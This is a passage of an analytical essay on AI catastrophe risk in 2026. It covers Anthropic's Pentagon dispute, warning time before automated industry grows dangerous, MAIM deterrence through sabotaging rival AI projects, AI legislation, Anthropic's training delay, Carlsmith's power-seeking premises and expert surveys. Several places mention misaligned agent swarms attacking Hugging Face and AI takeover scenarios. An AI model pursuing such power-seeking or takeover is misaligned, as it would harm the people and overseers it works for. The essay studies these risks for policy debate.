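Forethought's researchers had argued that contract terms would be hard to remove because a government cannot change them alone. The department could not change Anthropic's terms, but it could stop buying from Anthropic and punish the company for insisting on them. The April order also shows why relying on courts is risky, because judges defer most to the government in wartime, when armed forces are most likely to adopt AI in a hurry.

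On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in November, when Morse wrote that the court would probably grant it, because since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The California ruling remained in force when the appeals court decided against Anthropic. But even a complete victory for Anthropic would not oblige the Pentagon to accept its restrictions. Judge Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier, so limits that bind the government whichever company it buys from would have to come from legislation.

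## Would laws, rivals or caution stop the build-out?

Legislation takes years, so premise 4, that nobody would intervene in time, depends partly on how early people notice a danger. Expanding industry is easy to notice. A mine needs land, permits and a road, and a smelter needs a large grid connection. Satellites can photograph both sites long before either produces anything.

### How much warning would construction give?

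Software can spread with almost no warning. A connection of 10 gigabits a second can copy a model with a trillion parameters in under 15 minutes, and the copy can start work at once if a data centre has room for it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), worries about a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face but more capable. He thinks such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months.

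A factory network can't jump from small to large in that way. If it doubles every T years, people have this much warning:

warning = T × log₂(dangerous size ÷ size when people notice)

Suppose automated industry becomes dangerous when it makes 10 per cent of a country's output, and people notice it at 0.1 per cent. At Binder's main growth estimate, they have five to eight years before it becomes dangerous. If they notice only at 1 per cent, they have two and a half to four.

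Officials could refuse a permit or disconnect a power line well within that time, but a new law might come too late. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

People also have to want to intervene. A robot factory looks the same from above whether or not the AI running it is loyal, and a nearby town may welcome the tax revenue. Slow construction therefore gives much less protection when people have invited the AI to build, as they do in *AI 2027*.

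### Why it is hard to hold back alone

Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but thinks that stopping it entirely would be very hard. If one American state bans the robots, the factories move to a neighboring state. If the United States gives up the technology and China doesn't, China soon has a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both gave it up, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing it. Binder concludes that some country would allow the robots, since any country that did would be much richer within a few years.

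People inside AI companies describe a similar problem. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing everyone down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the standard model of this situation, the prisoner's dilemma, which can be illustrated with some invented numbers.

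| | Rival waits | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **We wait** | 70 for us | 10 for us |
| **We build** | 100 for us | 40 for us |

Building is better for us whatever the rival does, and the same is true for the rival. So both build and each gets 40, although each would have got 70 if both had waited.

The result can change if building is dangerous for everyone. Suppose any build-out has a chance q of ending in a disaster that leaves both countries with nothing. Building alone is then worth 100 × (1 − q), which is less than 70 if q is above 30 per cent. Each country now prefers to wait if it is sure the other is waiting too. Inspections could provide that assurance, but only if both governments take the danger seriously. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, and they warn that the United States could provoke a race by acting as if one had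 already begun.

Binder's argument also doesn't fully establish premise 4. People would have to stop a particular system or ruler before it became too strong, not keep robots out of every country for ever. Although an automated economy could eventually grow almost anywhere, the first ones will need advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. The governments that control those companies could hold back most other countries until those countries learned to make their own.

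### Missile defences and CFCs

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to build almost no defences against each other's long-range missiles. As in an AI race, each feared that the other would gain a decisive advantage. Each could check the other's compliance by photographing its radars and launch sites from satellites. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002, which shows that two hostile powers can hold back for thirty years.

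But seeing a building didn't settle what it was for. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. Soviet officials said it was for tracking spacecraft and didn't admit the violation until 1989. In those six years, an industry that doubled every year would grow 64-fold.

Missile defences also earned nobody a commercial fortune, so CFCs, the chemicals that once cooled most refrigerators, are a better test of Binder's point about temptation. CFCs damage the ozone layer, so governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to cut production. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the agreement, so a factory that moved to one of those countries would have lost most of its customers. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned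 CFC were rising again. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

The world can therefore restrain a profitable industry and catch cheats. But chemical companies had substitutes to sell, so the ban cost them fairly little. A country that gave up automated industry would have no substitute for an economy that doubled every year or two, and air samples could not reveal what an AI intended to do.

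### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Rivals might restrain each other without a treaty if each could wreck the other's bid for dominance. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Each state would watch its rivals for signs of such a bid, above all for AI systems doing AI research with no people involved. A state that saw these signs would start with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model's training, and could then move on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally attacks on other targets. A government that expected to lose its project this way would have less reason to start it. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens revenge after an attack, MAIM threatens action before the rival succeeds.

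Critics doubt that states could tell when to act. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky and Soares run, points out that companies automate their research gradually, so no single step clearly crosses the threshold for action. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) adds that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress because a better algorithm can matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less computing than they expected.

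False alarms could be common, and each could start a conflict. If one suspicious project in 50 were a real bid for dominance, and spies recognised 90 per cent of real bids but also mistook 10 per cent of harmless projects for real bids, about five out of six alarms would be false.

Sabotage might also achieve too little. Developers save their work as they train a model, so they can go back to the last good version. MIRI estimates that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In war games, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but the sabotage slowed the projects without stopping them.

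If developers protected their AI projects well against cyberattack, rivals could stop them only with missiles, and Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that this would be dangerously unstable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, though they think either might take the risk if it saw an intelligence explosion under way. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that the projects' security would also have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for a rival state to get in.

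Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that false alarms and surprise breakthroughs are dangers of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise red line. Nobody has brought down the US power grid with a cyberattack, although the government has never said exactly how it would respond. A threat can still be useful if it only slows a rival or makes it spend money on defences.

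Their last point is convincing, but it defends a way to gain time, not to prevent a bid for dominance. MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at advanced chip plants and large concentrations of computing. States could watch these more easily, but they would lose some of AI's benefits in the meantime. An early line would also make self-expanding industry easier to stop, because once factories and power stations are spread across a country, a saboteur has thousands of targets, most of which also supply civilians.

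### What the law requires at the end of 2026

None of the main AI laws and proposals limits how fast anyone may build automated factories. The American state laws apply to companies that develop the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is about 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest of them. An Illinois law, SB 315, will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

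These laws might expose a dangerous model before a factory owner buys it. But they place no duties on a mining company that runs its pits with another company's model.

The EU's AI Act comes closer, because its high-risk category includes AI that helps keep electricity, gas and water supplies safe. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. When those duties apply, they will govern how safely an AI does such a job but won't limit how much of a country's industry it may run.

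China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The controls could stop some automation technology from moving to a neighboring country, the problem Binder describes, but they would not slow construction inside China.

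The US federal government prefers voluntary promises. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump backed more data centres at the same time (TechSpot, 2026, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*).

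For now, ordinary rules about land, pollution and grid connections are the ones most likely to slow an automated mine. Officials can enforce them one site at a time. But these rules weren't written with AI in mind, and governments often relax them for projects they want.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Some AI companies have paused or delayed their own model training. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the July incident forced the company to pause its training. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, though no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and guard it better against theft.

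The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had earlier told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's call for a global brake was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). A delay in which the company gives up part of its lead is some evidence against that view, but its effect on AI progress is probably tiny. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues, and what its researchers learn during the six weeks can go into the later model.

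Amodei also wants companies to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. This would directly slow the feedback from AI to AI research. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days, and Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Lifland reports that the longer wait would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get a similar result for superintelligence, but they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not an independent check.

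Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after an earlier slowdown at Anthropic that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions by individual companies. Amodei agrees that companies should coordinate, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

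Amodei's own figures make it hard to avoid those negotiations. In September he hoped that slowing down would gain a year or two for safety work, but he estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If the United States slowed down alone for a year or two, it would probably lose its lead before the safety work was finished.

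## How likely is a catastrophe, and how are the estimates made?

Whether a slowdown is worth losing a lead over China depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is without the slowdown. Nobody can measure that probability, because there are no past AI takeovers to count. Forecasters either estimate the probability of the whole event directly or split it into steps and estimate the probability of each. Their estimates of a catastrophe range from about 0.1 per cent to more than 75 per cent.

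### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) made the best-known estimate of the chance that misaligned, power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Such a catastrophe would ruin humanity's long-term prospects but need not kill everyone. The estimate excludes cases where people use an obedient AI to take power.

The company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, how likely the same premises were. Carlsmith reports their final figures, from May 2023, in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

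| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 80% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
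| 5. They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **All six, multiplied** | **5.1%** | **0.2%** |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 per cent, without giving new figures for the separate premises. Modest changes to his original figures bring the total to about that level. Raising premises 3 and 5 from 40 to 60 per cent gives 11.6 per cent. Treating premises 1 and 2 as certain gives 9.9 per cent, and AI progress since 2021 has made both much more likely.

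If Carlsmith used the superforecasters' figures for premises 4 and 5 and kept his own for the rest, his total would fall to 0.25 per cent. His own low and high figures gave totals from about 1 to 40 per cent, and he admits that his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. The calculation is therefore more useful for finding out which premises matter than for estimating the total risk.

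### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Many sceptics reason similarly without doing the calculation. Steckler's list of obstacles and Marcus's complaint about *AI 2027* both rely on the fact that a series of events can't be more likely than the least likely event in it.

Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy* that such reasoning usually misleads. In his example, from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50 per cent chance, which made the nomination about 2 per cent likely. After Trump got through the first four, prediction markets gave him a 74 per cent chance of getting through the last two, compared with the 25 per cent implied by Silver's figures.

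Yudkowsky's main explanation is that each success should have changed Silver's view of Trump. Suppose, with invented figures, that Trump had a 20 per cent chance of being a strong candidate, with a 90 per cent chance of passing each stage, and an 80 per cent chance of being a weak one, with a 40 per cent chance of passing each. His chance of passing the first stage is then 50 per cent, as Silver thought. But his chance of passing all six is 11 per cent, and after four successes his chance of passing the last two is 72 per cent, close to the markets' estimate.

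Yudkowsky also complains that people forget other routes to the same result, and that they avoid probabilities near 0 or 100 per cent. Anyone who never gives a step more than 90 per cent can make an event look unlikely by listing enough steps, since ten steps at 90 per cent each multiply to about 35 per cent.

Soares (2021) makes a similar charge against Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. But both men also assigned probabilities to the same shorter argument, which has only three premises. Carlsmith's were 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again multiply to about 5 per cent. Soares's were 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to 77 per cent. The number of steps can't explain that gap. Soares believes that an AI could gain overwhelming power mainly by thinking, for instance by designing nanomachines, while Carlsmith finds it harder to come up with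 takeover scenarios that don't involve nanotechnology, biotechnology or unlimited hacking.

Carlsmith replies that some predictions do need several separate things to happen. His example is winning the lottery and, shortly afterwards, being hit by lightning while a shark is eating you. He accepts that a common cause, such as very fast AI progress or general incompetence, could make several of his premises true together. But he sees little connection between how hard alignment is and when powerful AI arrives.

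Multiplying the superforecasters' figures gives 0.2 per cent, but they said 1 per cent when asked for the overall probability directly. Yudkowsky would predict this bias, although multiplying a group's median answers can also distort the result. A fivefold error is serious but much too small to explain the difference between the superforecasters and Soares.

Splitting a forecast into steps can also exaggerate the danger. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith asks how we might avoid catastrophe rather than how we might reach a state where it is extremely unlikely. But if safety required five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance, the chance of safety would be only 33 per cent. A forecaster who lists the steps to disaster should also list the steps to safety and check whether the two estimates agree.

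Critics of AI risk multiply the probabilities of the steps to catastrophe, which is valid when every step is necessary and each probability takes the earlier steps into account. Carlsmith's premises 4 and 5 meet the first condition, because an AI could hardly disempower everyone without doing a trillion dollars of damage. Opponents are right to object to multiplying when the steps share a cause or the list omits a route to catastrophe. Carlsmith would add only a percentage point or two for AI power-seeking that doesn't fit his premises, but a coup by people using an obedient AI is a separate route. If a misaligned takeover and a coup each had a 5 per cent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be almost 10 per cent.

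### What surveys find

The most informative recent survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Between 19 May and 10 June, the institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The median expert gave these probabilities:

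| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis is already more than a capable assistant, but robots are still far from the rapid scenario. The best estimate from this survey is probably between the two rows. That estimate would include an AI-designed plague that led to no takeover, but not a takeover that left most people alive.

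Smaller disasters seem much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent, and the public 35 per cent. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. Experts gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly. That is relevant to the danger of obedient AI, though democracies can also fail for other reasons.

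Another survey, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts in late 2025. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk to have at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports from the survey a one-in-five chance that, within five years, AI will gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions.

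But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion, so Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $160 billion in 2021 dollars, would qualify. The question format may also have raised the estimates. MIT FutureTech explains that experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, assuming that companies and governments carried on as usual. An expert who had no idea and spread the points evenly would have given catastrophe 20 per cent.

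The wording of a question can change people's estimates. In a survey published in 2023, members of the public put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5 per cent when they answered in percentages, but at 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X".

Estimates also depend on who is asked. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers from 5 to 95 per cent. People who think the risk is tiny rarely attend such a summit. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes months of discussion between 22 people, some worried about AI risk and some sceptical. The worried group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent,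 and the discussion brought them little closer.

### What insiders say

Several prominent warnings in 2026 were personal opinions. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano telling an audience in Toronto in November that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Many reports of his resignation cited a chance of more than 10 per cent that humans would go extinct within ten years. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that this was the estimate of another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* says that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that estimate "not unreasonable".

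These people know the technology well, and some have seen systems that the public hasn't, so their views are worth hearing, particularly on how fast AI is improving. But they have no special knowledge of how armies or governments would respond. They also aren't all predicting the same thing. Christiano's figure is for an AI takeover, which everyone might survive, while Hubinger's is for everyone's death.

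### Does being right about AI progress help?

Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public did worst, because they expected much less progress than there was. AI experts were also too cautious, though less so, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 per cent by September.

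Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40 per cent and the actual result was 40.7. Superforecasters may also be adjusting their forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2028, two years earlier than the date experts forecast.

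Todd's results are a good reason to distrust low estimates of catastrophe that depend on slow progress. In the institute's survey, the median expert's figure for 2100 rises from 2 to 10 per cent if progress is rapid, which suggests how large the correction might be. But the superforecasters who studied Carlsmith's argument thought powerful AI by 2070 more likely than he did. Their total was lower than his because they expected people to contain the damage, and a record of predicting test scores is weak evidence about whether they are right.

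Catastrophe forecasts are also very hard to score. Someone who expects a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe spread evenly over 75 years expects about 0.3 per cent a year, so another safe year is little evidence against their forecast. Christiano's forecast is easier to test, because three years without a catastrophe would be real evidence against a high risk in that period. Forecasts of smaller disasters will be more useful still. The experts' answers imply roughly a 15 per cent chance of a major AI-caused disaster by 2031, and people's response to one would be evidence about premise 5.

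### Where optimists and pessimists part

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several AI models to analyze what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI risk between 2018 and March 2026. They sorted each guest's reasons into facts, forecasts, definitions, values and causal claims, then looked for points where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree mainly about whether AI failures will come slowly enough, and stay small enough, for people to correct them. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks good AI systems will block bad ones much as spam filters block unwanted mail. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can keep a superintelligence under control permanently. He compares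 permanent control to a perpetual motion machine, because software that keeps changing itself would have to remain free of serious faults forever. He also points out that people can recover from an ordinary cyberattack but not from extinction.

The wider debate about existential risk shows a similar pattern. Claims about causes made up 40 per cent of the basic disagreements, and forecasts another 26 per cent. Facts about the present made up 19 per cent, half their share of the arguments, and values made up 11 per cent. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample, and Koçak and colleagues do not judge who is right. Still, Carlsmith and the superforecasters also differ most over whether people would contain the damage, and Soares expects hardly any failures large enough to frighten the world but small enough to survive.

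Values matter more in Carlsmith's premise 6, which holds that permanent human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The superforecasters gave this a 40 per cent chance, compared with Carlsmith's 95 per cent. Carlsmith considers it largely a philosophical question, and evidence about AI progress would not settle it.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object to the whole discussion. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She notes that AI executives issued their warnings in September, just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. She also notes that investment in AI safety may enrich the same people as investment in AI. Ball also objects less to the probabilities than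 to letting the industry set the terms of the debate.

The executives' motives don't change the size of the risk. Some evidence also suggests that the warnings don't distract people from AI's present harms. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential threats from AI made people more worried about those threats but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

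Those experiments measured what individuals worry about, not how legislators spend their time, so the objection may still be right about politics. A parliament that spends a year on extinction has less time for polluted water near data centres. But many of the problems overlap. The experts in the MIT study ranked false information and the concentration of power among the most severe risks, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Lennard's examples of present harm include AI used in war. Limits on military AI would address her concern and make it harder for a small group to seize power.
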